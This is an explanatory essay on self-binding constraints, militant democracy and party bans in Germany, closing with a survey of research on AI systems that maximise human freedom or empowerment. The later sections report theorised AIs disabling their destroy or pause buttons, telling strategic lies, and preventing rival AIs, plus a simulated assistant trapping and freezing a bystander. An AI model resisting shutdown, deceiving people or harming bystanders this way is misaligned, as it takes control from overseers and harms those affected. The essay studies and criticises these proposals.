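Ulysses gave up far more freedom than a borrower does, though only briefly. In the *Odyssey*, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain why a rational person might restrict his own future choices.

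During the Sirens' song, Ulysses has less freedom of movement than most slaves, but his crew unties him afterward, and without the ropes he would have died. A constraint serves later choice if it eventually leaves a person with more options than he would otherwise have had, and with the power to reconsider. If that time never comes, the constraint ends choice. By this test, even a fairly long constraint can be worth accepting. Gamblers in Britain can bar themselves from online betting sites for six months, a year or five years, and can't change their minds before the period is over. A compulsive gambler who does this may keep a house he would otherwise have lost.

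Ulysses also knew what he would beg for and why he shouldn't get it, but a monk who vows lifelong obedience at twenty knows much less about what he will want at fifty. The longer a constraint lasts, the stronger the case for a way out, but the way out must not be so easy that the constraint fails when needed. One solution is to let somebody else decide when to lift the constraint. If the ship caught fire during the song, a sensible crew would untie Ulysses whatever he had ordered. He would then depend on their judgment, so a crew that wanted the ship for itself could leave him tied to the mast.

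### Tolerating the intolerant

A majority that votes to end elections gives away its own freedom and also that of the people who voted against it and of children who couldn't vote. Mill's reason for refusing to enforce a slave contract is therefore even stronger here, but it is harder to say when to intervene, because a party that hopes to end elections is at first only a group of people talking.

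Popper had such groups in mind in his paradox of tolerance, the warning that unlimited tolerance destroys itself. He thought it would be very unwise to suppress intolerant ideas as long as people could answer them with rational argument and public opinion kept them in check. But he still claimed the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their supporters might refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen, and teach them to answer arguments with "fists or pistols."

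But in the same passage, Popper said that any movement preaching intolerance puts itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance should be a crime, like incitement to murder. This is hard to reconcile with his condition. Forty people who preach intolerance in a rented hall and lose every argument would be criminals, even though they are harmless by his condition.

Rawls proposed a narrower rule in *A Theory of Justice*. He thought members of an intolerant sect have no right to complain if others treat them as they would treat others, but it doesn't follow that others may suppress them. A just society may restrict the sect's freedom only when the tolerant "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. The forty people in the hall would be free to continue. Rawls expected that members of such a sect would often come to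 value free institutions after living under them. If a sect was already too strong or growing too quickly for that to happen, he thought philosophy alone couldn't settle what to do.

### Militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who moved to the United States after the Nazis took power, thought that tolerant democracies had let fascists destroy them. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (Loewenstein, 1937) describes how a fascist party used free speech to ridicule the state, seats in parliament to paralyse it, and freedom of association to build a private army. Because the party was careful to look legal, democrats believed that their own principles forbade them to stop it. Germany's parliament passed a law to protect the republic after assassins killed the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922, but the courts weakened it. A 1932 ban on political uniforms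 lasted less than two months.

The Nazis kept up the appearance of legality in 1933. After a fire at the Reichstag, the German parliament building, the president suspended basic rights under an emergency power meant to protect public order. On 23 March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority, and the Nazis and their nationalist allies had only about 53% of the seats. The Catholic Centre Party and several smaller parties joined them, and the act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. Less than four months later, the Nazi party was the only legal party.

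This was hardly a free decision to give up freedom. The Nazis kept all 81 Communist deputies and some of the Social Democrats away by arresting them or driving them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. The act would still have passed if every absent deputy had attended and opposed it, because its 444 votes were more than two-thirds of all 647 seats. But nobody can know how the Centre Party would have voted without the threats.

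Loewenstein wanted democracies to pass laws against each fascist tactic, and he found that many had already begun. He listed fourteen kinds of measure, including bans on subversive parties, private armies and political uniforms, limits on what newspapers could publish about democratic institutions, and a special political police. He compared these measures to the suspension of rights in wartime. He was willing to violate fundamental principles to save them, and he accepted the phrase "authoritarian" democracy.

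Loewenstein's evidence that the measures worked was weak. He credited them with controlling fascism in the democracies that had adopted them, but Austria had outlawed both Nazis and Communists in 1933, and by 1937 he counted it among the one-party authoritarian states. In Czechoslovakia, the outlawed German National Socialists returned under a new name and won more votes than any other party in 1935. Loewenstein knew that Germany's ban on socialism from 1878 to 1890 had failed to destroy the Social Democrats. He answered that socialism was an idea, whereas fascism was only a technique for gaining power. But a government could say it was banning only a technique for gaining power, whatever movement it wanted to ban.

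### Laws that parliament can't pass

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) contains the best-known system of this kind. Under Article 18, people who abuse freedom of expression, assembly or certain other rights to fight the "free democratic basic order" forfeit those rights. Article 21 makes parties unconstitutional if they seek to undermine or abolish that order, or to endanger the country's existence. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can decide either kind of case. The first four attempts to use Article 18 failed. The court has banned two parties, a successor to the Nazi Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

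Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law bars parliament from passing any constitutional amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule that all state authority comes from the people. It also protects the division of Germany into states. Even a unanimous vote for another Enabling Act would be void, just as a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void even if the seller wants to sign it.

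It is puzzling how a legislature that is free to do anything could bind itself in this way. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), compared the problem to the question of whether an omnipotent God can give up his omnipotence. He distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A legislature with *continuing* power can always make or repeal any law, so it can never bind its successors. A legislature with *self-embracing* power can bind them, but it loses its unlimited power once it does. No legislature can have both. The same ambiguity affects the numbered argument against unbounded freedom, because an agent that can break every constraint it places on itself can't bind itself, while an agent that can bind itself may not keep its unbounded freedom.

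British lawyers have traditionally said that Parliament has the continuing kind. In 2011, Parliament passed an act under which the House of Commons could usually call an early election only if two-thirds of its members agreed. The government failed to get that support on 28 October 2019, so the next day it introduced a short bill that needed only a simple majority, and the country voted in December. A German parliament might try something similar by repealing Article 79(3) before abolishing elections. Most German constitutional lawyers think the article also protects itself, although it doesn't say so.

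Living voters may also ask why they should accept limits that dead ones chose. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years. The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended lasting constitutions in "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988) by arguing that their rules create powers as well as limiting them. Millions of people can't decide anything together until they have rules about who votes, when, and how to count the result. If each generation had to settle these matters again, it would have less time to govern. Rules that protect the opposition also help voters discover a government's mistakes and vote differently next time.

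Holmes's argument supports rules that help later voters change course, but not all constitutional rules do this. The US Constitution, for example, forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Elster also became more sceptical, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitution writers are usually trying to bind others, so comparing them to a man who asks his own crew to tie him up is often misleading.

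### Who decides which party is dangerous?

Somebody has to identify the enemies of freedom before the state can restrict them, and may identify the wrong people. In most of the countries Loewenstein surveyed, the government decided which groups were illegal, though in some the groups could appeal to a court. He described a Swiss bill of 1936 that named only the Communists, who he thought had less chance in Switzerland than in perhaps any other European democracy. He also suspected the Swiss government of leaning toward fascism.

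Governments may also use such powers to end freedom, as the Nazis did with the emergency power of 1933. Democracies have also misused them. e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarizes an essay by the historian Udi Greenberg, who argues that the idea of militant democracy influenced the US government when it held Japanese Americans in camps during the Second World War. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, concludes that Loewenstein's theory is a form of conservatism that can harm democracy.

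Someone who wanted only the most freedom would have to compare the danger that a party will abolish elections with the danger that a government will misuse the power to ban parties. Suppose a country has 100 units of freedom a year, and a party that abolished elections would cut this to 40 for thirty years, a loss of 1,800 units. Banning the party would take 3 units a year from its supporters for ten years, or 30 in all. The ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than about 1.7 percentage points. But if the power to ban parties also raises by 5 points the chance that some later government will use it to abolish elections, the ban must lower the first danger by more than about 6.7 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well.

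German law tries to reduce the risk that party bans are abused by separating those who can request a ban from those who decide on it. Only the federal government and the two chambers of parliament can apply for one, as news.at's *Gutachten* explains, and the Constitutional Court makes the final decision. At least six of the eight judges on the panel must agree to a ban.

### Elected governments that weaken democracy

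Party bans were designed to stop movements outside the government from taking over a democracy. In *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, Ginsburg and Huq (2018) are more worried about "death by a thousand cuts" and warn that older defences may no longer work. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, found in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic. Freedom of expression was getting worse in 44 countries.

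Hungary is the best-known example in the European Union. The Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote in 2010, which gave it two-thirds of the seats. It wrote a new constitution, changed the election rules, filled the constitutional court with its own nominees, and put many policies into laws that only another two-thirds majority could change. Other democracies have done several of these things separately, and the Hungarian government did them without banning the opposition. Popper's and Rawls's conditions give little guidance here because no single step looks like an attack on free institutions. Banning a party is also of little use once it controls the institutions that would impose the ban.

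Banning a party early has its own risks. In 2008, six of the eleven judges on Turkey's constitutional court voted to close the governing party, one short of the seven needed. The party later weakened the courts and prosecuted its opponents. Supporters of bans can call this a missed opportunity, but critics can reply that the court had already closed several Kurdish and Islamist parties, and that the attempt to close the governing party gave the government a reason to bring the judges under control.

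### Should Germany ban the AfD?

Germany now has to decide whether to act against Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that won 20.8% of the vote in the 2025 federal election. In June 2026, the Society for Civil Rights, a group that brings court cases to defend basic rights, published a legal opinion concluding that the party is unconstitutional. According to news.at, the opinion argues that the AfD aims to lower the legal status of foreigners, Muslims and Germans from immigrant families, and to prosecute opponents for political reasons. It also concludes that no remaining faction in the party publicly and consistently opposes the radicals.

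A Cologne court had been more cautious in February, in an interim ruling on whether the domestic intelligence service could classify the whole AfD as extremist. The court found it sufficiently certain that some people in the party were working against the democratic order, but it didn't think they shaped the party enough to make the party as a whole hostile to the constitution. The main case is still undecided.

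By August, 1,051 lawyers, judges, prosecutors and legal trainees had signed a letter calling for a ban on the AfD. n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reports that the defence minister and the premier of Baden-Württemberg also wanted ban proceedings, though they didn't expect the court to ban the whole party. The blogger Hans-Dieter Nichau notes in *unerwartet* (2026) that the AfD then won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September. By early October, none of the three bodies that can apply for a ban had done so. In a May poll reported in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47% of respondents opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

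The court's test makes it difficult to time a ban. In 2017, the court found that the neo-Nazi NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order but declined to ban it because it was too weak to succeed. The AfD is strong enough, but that also means a ban would take away the party that millions of people chose. IBTimes UK's *What Is Alternative for Germany?* quotes the party's deputy spokesman, Stefan Möller, as saying that lawyers who want to eliminate a party with 30–40% of the vote want to ban democracy. The Nazis won nearly 44% of the vote in March 1933, so popularity doesn't show that a party would allow itself to lose the next election. But Möller has a point about the harm a ban could do. Many AfD voters would probably look for a successor, and if the court rejected the application, the party could present the judgment as proof that it is democratic.

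Germany has also adopted a defence that restricts freedom much less than banning a party. Until December 2024, a simple majority in parliament could have changed the number of judges on the Constitutional Court or the length of their terms, as governments elsewhere have done to gain control of a court. Parliament then wrote these rules into the Basic Law, so changing them now takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The amendment doesn't stop anyone from founding a party, voting for it or winning an election, but it also wouldn't keep an AfD state government from misusing the police or schools under its control.

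## What would an AI do if its only goal were human freedom?

An AI whose only goal was human freedom would often have to decide whether to take away one choice to protect many later ones, as a court does when it refuses to enforce a slave contract. Unlike the simulated agents that sought options for themselves, it would have a reason to care whether people were trapped. But it would need some way to decide what counts as freedom, whose freedom comes first when people conflict, and whether people should be free to switch it off.

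The goal is attractive because nobody knows how to tell a machine everything that people want. People disagree with each other, change their minds and often can't describe their own values. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum essay, starts from the idea that power over the future is useful for nearly any final goal. If so, an AI could help people by giving them more power, even if it didn't know how they would use it.

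### Asking people how free they feel

In *Freedom Is All We Need*, Glisic defines freedom as the extent to which a person can exercise their values. He thinks people feel free when they can do this, so the feeling sums up all their values, including those they aren't aware of. Being unable to levitate doesn't make him feel unfree, because levitating is impossible, and neither does being forbidden to rob his neighbour, because he has no wish to.

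Each person would have a freedom score between 0 and 1, and the AI would try to raise the total. It might ask everyone from time to time how free they feel on a scale of 1 to 10. People could also divide 100 points among their values to show which matter most. Glisic calls this scaffolding and says it may turn out to be fatally flawed.

Glisic's definition has the same weakness as freedom rankings based on preferences, because an AI could raise people's scores by teaching them to want less. He worries about similar tricks, such as drugs or brain implants that make people feel free. As a safeguard, he would require the AI to answer every question truthfully. Anyone could then ask whether it was drugging them, and their score would drop if the answer was yes. But a contented person might never ask, and an AI that taught people to want less wouldn't have to lie about it.

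Some evidence suggests that people approve of AI systems that weaken their control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations with language models, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. In some of these, the model wrote entire personal messages, which users seem to have sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The finding suggests that people's own reports could be a poor guide to how much power they have, although approving of a conversation isn't the same as feeling free.

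Glisic adds other restrictions. The AI must never harm a person or separate loved ones without their consent, however much freedom this would produce. It may lower one person's score only if that is unavoidable and others gain several times as much. If such acts always reduced freedom in the long run, an AI that predicted their effects correctly would avoid them anyway. The restrictions therefore matter when the AI is mistaken, or when harming someone really would raise the total. In the second case, Glisic gives up some freedom to protect something else, which suggests that freedom alone is not quite enough.

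Glisic also isn't sure how to combine people's freedom scores. Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the third has a curable disease. If the AI maximizes the average, it has a reason to let that person die, because the average would rise from 0.7 to 0.85. If it maximizes the sum, it has a reason to save that person, but it could also raise the sum by increasing the population. Glisic would adjust for population size, though he isn't sure what side effects this would have.

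### When one person's freedom blocks another's

A reader of the essay objected that one person's freedom to bring about a certain future conflicts with someone else's freedom to prevent it. Glisic replied that the AI would look for ways to serve both people, and that each might be able to fulfil 70% of their values at first, then 75%, then 80%, as the AI became more capable and inventive.

Invention can ease many conflicts. If one villager wants a faster road and another wants a quiet valley, a cheap way to dig tunnels could give both most of what they want. But if one wants to cut down the village oak and the other wants to keep it, one of them will lose, and the AI can only make it up to the loser in some other way. Invention helps even less when people's values concern how others live. On Glisic's definition, a man who wants all his neighbours to follow his religion is less free whenever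 they refuse. McKay avoids this problem by counting only choices that are a person's own to make.

The same reader imagined someone who demands something on Monday and complains about its consequences on Tuesday. Glisic thought the AI should put less effort into helping people with such volatile values until they become more consistent. This would save resources, but it would penalize people for changing their minds, which is one of the main things they need freedom for.

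Glisic also wants every superintelligent AI to have the same goal and to prevent the creation of any AI with a different one. He argues that even a hostile AI without rivals would be willing to wait, perhaps 100 or 500 years, before turning on people if this raised its chance of success from 95% to 99.99%. The reader doubted that it would need nearly so long. The plan would also limit the freedom of later generations, who would have had no say in choosing the goal and couldn't replace it if it turned out to be a bad one.

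### Counting the goals people could attain

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham would measure what people can do instead of how they feel. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe an AI that doesn't know what anyone wants and doesn't try to guess. It has a model of the world, a list of goals that people might have, and a model of how people would act if they had each goal, including their mistakes. It uses these to calculate human power in four steps:

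1. *One goal.* A goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. Her capability, C, is the chance that she attains it, reduced for each step of delay.
2. *One person.* Her power is I = log₂ ΣCᶻ, where the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent z is the preference for reliability.
3. *Everyone at one time.* The group's power is P = −log₂ Σ2^(−xI), where the sum covers all the people and x is the aversion to inequality between them.
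4. *Everyone over time.* Long-term power is L = −log₂ E[(Σgᵗ 2^(−yP))ʳ]. The sum covers each time step t from now on, E is the average over the possible futures, g is the weight of each step relative to the one before, y is the aversion to inequality over time, and r is the aversion to uncertainty.

The AI chooses actions with a higher L more often, but doesn't always choose the one with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham want this because the AI's model could be wrong and the formula probably misses some aspects of power.

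In the second step, someone who can choose between two outcomes for certain has 1 bit of power. If z is 2, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, has 0 bits. She can attain any of four goals, but each only half the time, so her power is the logarithm of 4 × (½)² = 1, which is 0. If a random process picks one of four equally likely outcomes whatever she does, she has −2 bits. An AI with this goal would therefore have no reason to add randomness to people's lives, whereas the maximum occupancy agents sometimes valued randomness.

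### Why six options can be better than a hundred

Counting options rates a longer menu higher, even though people choose worse from long menus. Heitzig and Potham model this with a rationality parameter, b. Someone with rationality b is eᵇ times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option, or about 7.4 times when b is 2. With k options and a b of 2, she gets what she wants with probability 7.4/(7.4 + k − 1).

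The table shows her power when z is also 2, alongside her empowerment, which here depends only on the number of options.

| Options | Chance of getting what she wants | Power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.6 |

The best number of options is about (eᵇ − 1)/(z − 1), which is 6.4 here, so the AI would probably offer her six. It would offer about 19 to someone with a rationality of 3. An AI that maximized empowerment would offer as many as possible.

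This stops the AI from adding car colours forever, but it doesn't make the AI offer a train. If the list of possible goals has a separate entry for each shade of blue, six blue cars score as well as six different ways to travel. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the measure would be distorted if the list divided some goals more finely than others. Their alternative is to treat every state in the AI's model of the world as a possible goal, but someone still has to decide how finely the model divides the world.

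A person might also object to an AI that hid 94 options because it expected her to choose badly, and say she wanted a search function instead. That expectation may also affect what the AI lets her know. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied AI assistants that, unlike Heitzig and Potham's, try to serve what a person wants. They found that this kind of human error can give an assistant a reason to interfere with what the person observes.

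### One person's last bit of power

The third step determines whose power counts most. If x is 2, each person adds 2^(−2I) to a total that the AI tries to keep low. Someone with 1 bit of power adds 1/4, and someone with none adds 1.

If four people have 1 bit each, the total is 1. If one of them loses his bit, he alone adds 1, and the other three always add something, however powerful they become. The total therefore stays above 1, so no gain to those three can make up for his loss.

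He has less protection in a larger group. With four others instead of three, the total starts at 1.25. If he loses his last bit and each of the others ends up with more than 2 bits, the total falls below 1.25 and the AI counts this as an improvement. To stop the AI from taking one person's last bit, however much 1,000 others gain, x would have to be about 10. Heitzig and Potham admit that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

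The formula also gives an answer when two people want incompatible things. Suppose Ann and Ben care only about whether the village oak stands, and the AI considers each equally likely to want it or not. If Ann decides, she always gets her way, and Ben gets his only when they agree, which is half the time. She has 1 bit and he has −1. If they toss a coin for who decides, each gets their way 75% of the time and has about 0.17 bits. With x at 2, the AI would prefer the coin because the total is lower, at 1.6 instead of 4.25. No method can raise the average chance above 75%, because one of them has to lose whenever they disagree.

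The fourth step applies a similar calculation across years. Suppose y is 1 and later years count as much as this one. If the group's power is 0 this year and 4 next year, the two years add 1 + 1/16. If it is 2 in both years, they add ¼ + ¼. The AI prefers the steady path because its total is smaller.

These settings determine how the AI treats the weak, the unlucky and the unborn. Because they determine how much one person's freedom counts against another's, someone who cared only about freedom would have no obvious way to choose them.

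### Promises and second thoughts

Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a simple case, an AI free to do anything to increase human power would still bind itself. Suppose an AI controls a drawbridge and would raise it only at noon. A farmer who doesn't know this has to allow for the chance that the bridge will be up whenever she arrives. If the AI makes a binding commitment to this schedule, its behavior doesn't change, but she can now plan her trips to market. She can attain at least as many of her goals as before, and usually more.

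The proof covers one perfectly rational person who takes seriously every action the AI hasn't ruled out. It also assumes that the AI can bind itself and always chooses the best action. Heitzig and Potham (2025) presented an earlier version of the theory in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where the AI assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it was realistic. The later proof only requires the person to think such actions are possible.

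An AI whose only goal was human freedom would permanently give up some of its own freedom of action, because people's freedom depends on knowing what it will do. This answers the numbered argument better than the example of the careful driver at the bridge, who obeyed the weight limit but could have changed his mind the next day. Premise 3 says that an unbounded agent may break any constraint, but this agent would have a reason to limit itself.

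The AI would also check before carrying out some orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong order or the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys immediately, her capability is 89%. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when her answers don't match, her capability rises to 96%. Asking twice is slightly worse than asking once because of the extra delay. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to obey eventually, even when the order leaves her with fewer options, because otherwise she couldn't attain the goal behind the order, whereas an AI that only tried to keep her options open might refuse to let her board a submarine.

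Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, though they haven't proved it. For example, if everyone expects traffic to keep left, an AI that drove on the right would make it harder for people to get anywhere. This argument gives the AI no reason to follow a norm that helps nobody, such as the ban on fishing from the bridge.

### Who may switch it off?

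The AI treats itself as one of the structures that human power depends on. Heitzig and Potham let it disable either of two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A person has more power while the AI is running, because it helps her, and a working button gives her another option.

For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working, because people would lose its help forever if they destroyed it, but only for a while if they paused it. It leaves the destroy button working only if it thinks people will almost never press it. It disables the pause button too if people seem likely to press it often, or if they would lose too much power while the AI was paused.

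In one example, a person has 100 units of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI leaves the pause button working if the chance that she presses it at each step is below about 1 in 11. The AI would probably be harder to stop than this suggests. The calculation treats 100 and 90 as numbers of goals, but the paper defines power in bits. A difference of 10 bits means about 1,000 times as many goals. Using bits in the paper's formula, with both kinds of inequality aversion set to 1, lowers the limit to about 1 in 1,000.

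By the same formula, the AI becomes less willing to keep a pause button as people come to rely on it more. If it only doubled the number of goals a person could attain, it would always prefer a working pause button to none. If it multiplied that number by eight, it would keep the button only if the chance of a pause was below about 14%.

Mill would have recognized the reasoning, since the AI refuses to let people make one choice that would take away many later ones. But if Mill's judge is wrong about a contract, people can still get what they need from him. People need a destroy button mainly in case the AI is wrong about its own usefulness, and the calculation leaves out that possibility by assuming that the AI's help makes people more powerful. Heitzig and Potham do warn that an AI could develop a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, and they call for independent experts to try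 to break the approach.

One proposal is to make the AI assume that it might stop working or become corrupted at any time. It would then have a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. This might make it less reluctant to be paused, but it would still decide for itself how likely it was to fail.

### Useful lies

An AI with this goal might also mislead people about each other. In the earlier example, two towns keep repairing their old bridge because neither can build a better one alone. The AI could tell each town that the other had already started work on a new bridge. Both would then join in and soon have it built.

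Heitzig and Potham accept that their AI might mislead people when true beliefs would leave them with less power. They suggest penalizing it for any gap between how people expect each other to act and how it predicts they will act. That would give it a reason to share its predictions. But the penalty has to outweigh the power people would gain from a lie, so it works by giving the AI a goal besides human power.

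The AI could gain power for itself without intending to. If it does research and shares everything it learns, some results may be useful only to an agent that can understand them. People would become more powerful, but the AI might gain much more. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this would be a problem.

All of this is theory. The proofs cover toy models with one or a few people, and several predictions, including the one about lying, have no formal analysis to support them. Heitzig and Potham planned a companion paper to test the approach and find ways to calculate human power in larger worlds, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

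### Helping one person by trapping another

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested simpler goals of this kind in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. They put three simulated agents on a small grid: an assistant, the user it was trying to help, and a bystander. In the main test, the user and the bystander each had to touch a key and then reach a star. The two weren't competing, since both could stand on the star at once.

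The assistant had no information about the key or the star. It learned to maximize the user's empowerment, which it estimated by simulating random moves by the user. The user started in a corner behind a box. The assistant freed the user by pushing the box into a hallway, where the box trapped the bystander. It could have freed the user just as well by stepping aside, or pulled the box back afterward, but it did neither because its goal didn't take the bystander into account.

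The same thing happened with three other measures of the user's options, and with assistants that could only push boxes or could move them from a distance. In one version, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four time steps. It learned to do this more often as training went on, though no one had rewarded it for harming anybody.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of one grid by moving the key and the star. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. But all 110 versions had the same walls and boxes, including a narrow passage that a box could block, so the 96% doesn't measure how often an assistant would trap someone in other surroundings. Yang and colleagues say this doesn't happen in every layout.

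Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, an assistant that maximizes the sum of both people's empowerment, in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached the star less often than before.

Adding the two numbers also fails to protect the weaker person. If the assistant can take the bystander from 1 bit to 0 and the user from 1 bit to 3, the sum rises from 2 to 3. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with x at 2, the assistant would reject this trade, because the total it tries to keep low would rise from 0.5 to about 1.02. The experiment therefore supports their decision to give most weight to the least powerful. It doesn't show that an AI could apply their formula in a hospital, where the people in a corridor might include a surgeon, a visitor and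 a patient who can't move.

### Naming the structures to protect

People may not notice when they lose power gradually, unlike a bystander who can see the box that traps him. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes what Jan Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, the state and culture come to rely less on human participation and then drift away from human interests. This can happen without any AI seizing control.

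An AI that maximized human power should resist this, since people would become less able to attain their goals. But it would have to predict how changes to things like wages, elections and newspapers affect people's power. A government that needs taxes from its citizens has a reason to listen to them, and an AI that took over their jobs might not predict that the government would stop listening. Such an error would be hard to correct if its effects took twenty years to appear.

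Developers could instead write guidelines that require an AI to respect people's choices and to protect specific structures, such as courts, elections and a free press. The AI wouldn't have to work out that an independent court makes people freer. It would also be much easier for other people to check whether the AI was following these guidelines than to check a calculation about everyone's possible goals.

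Someone has to write the list, though, and it might protect arrangements that only seem necessary, as Unger warned, or leave out an institution that nobody has needed yet. A rule against undermining the courts also doesn't settle what the AI should do when the government has filled them with its own supporters. An AI that understood what courts were for might handle that case better than one that only had the rule.

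The two approaches can be combined. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that a formal measure of power isn't necessarily a suitable target for an AI to maximize. Heitzig and Potham suggest that their measure could instead set a limit. An AI could help a particular person with what she wants, but reject any action that it expects to reduce humanity's long-term power below its present level. Such an AI would be less likely to reorganize people's lives to raise a score. It could still conclude that letting people destroy it would reduce their power below that limit, so the list would have to include their ability to switch it off.
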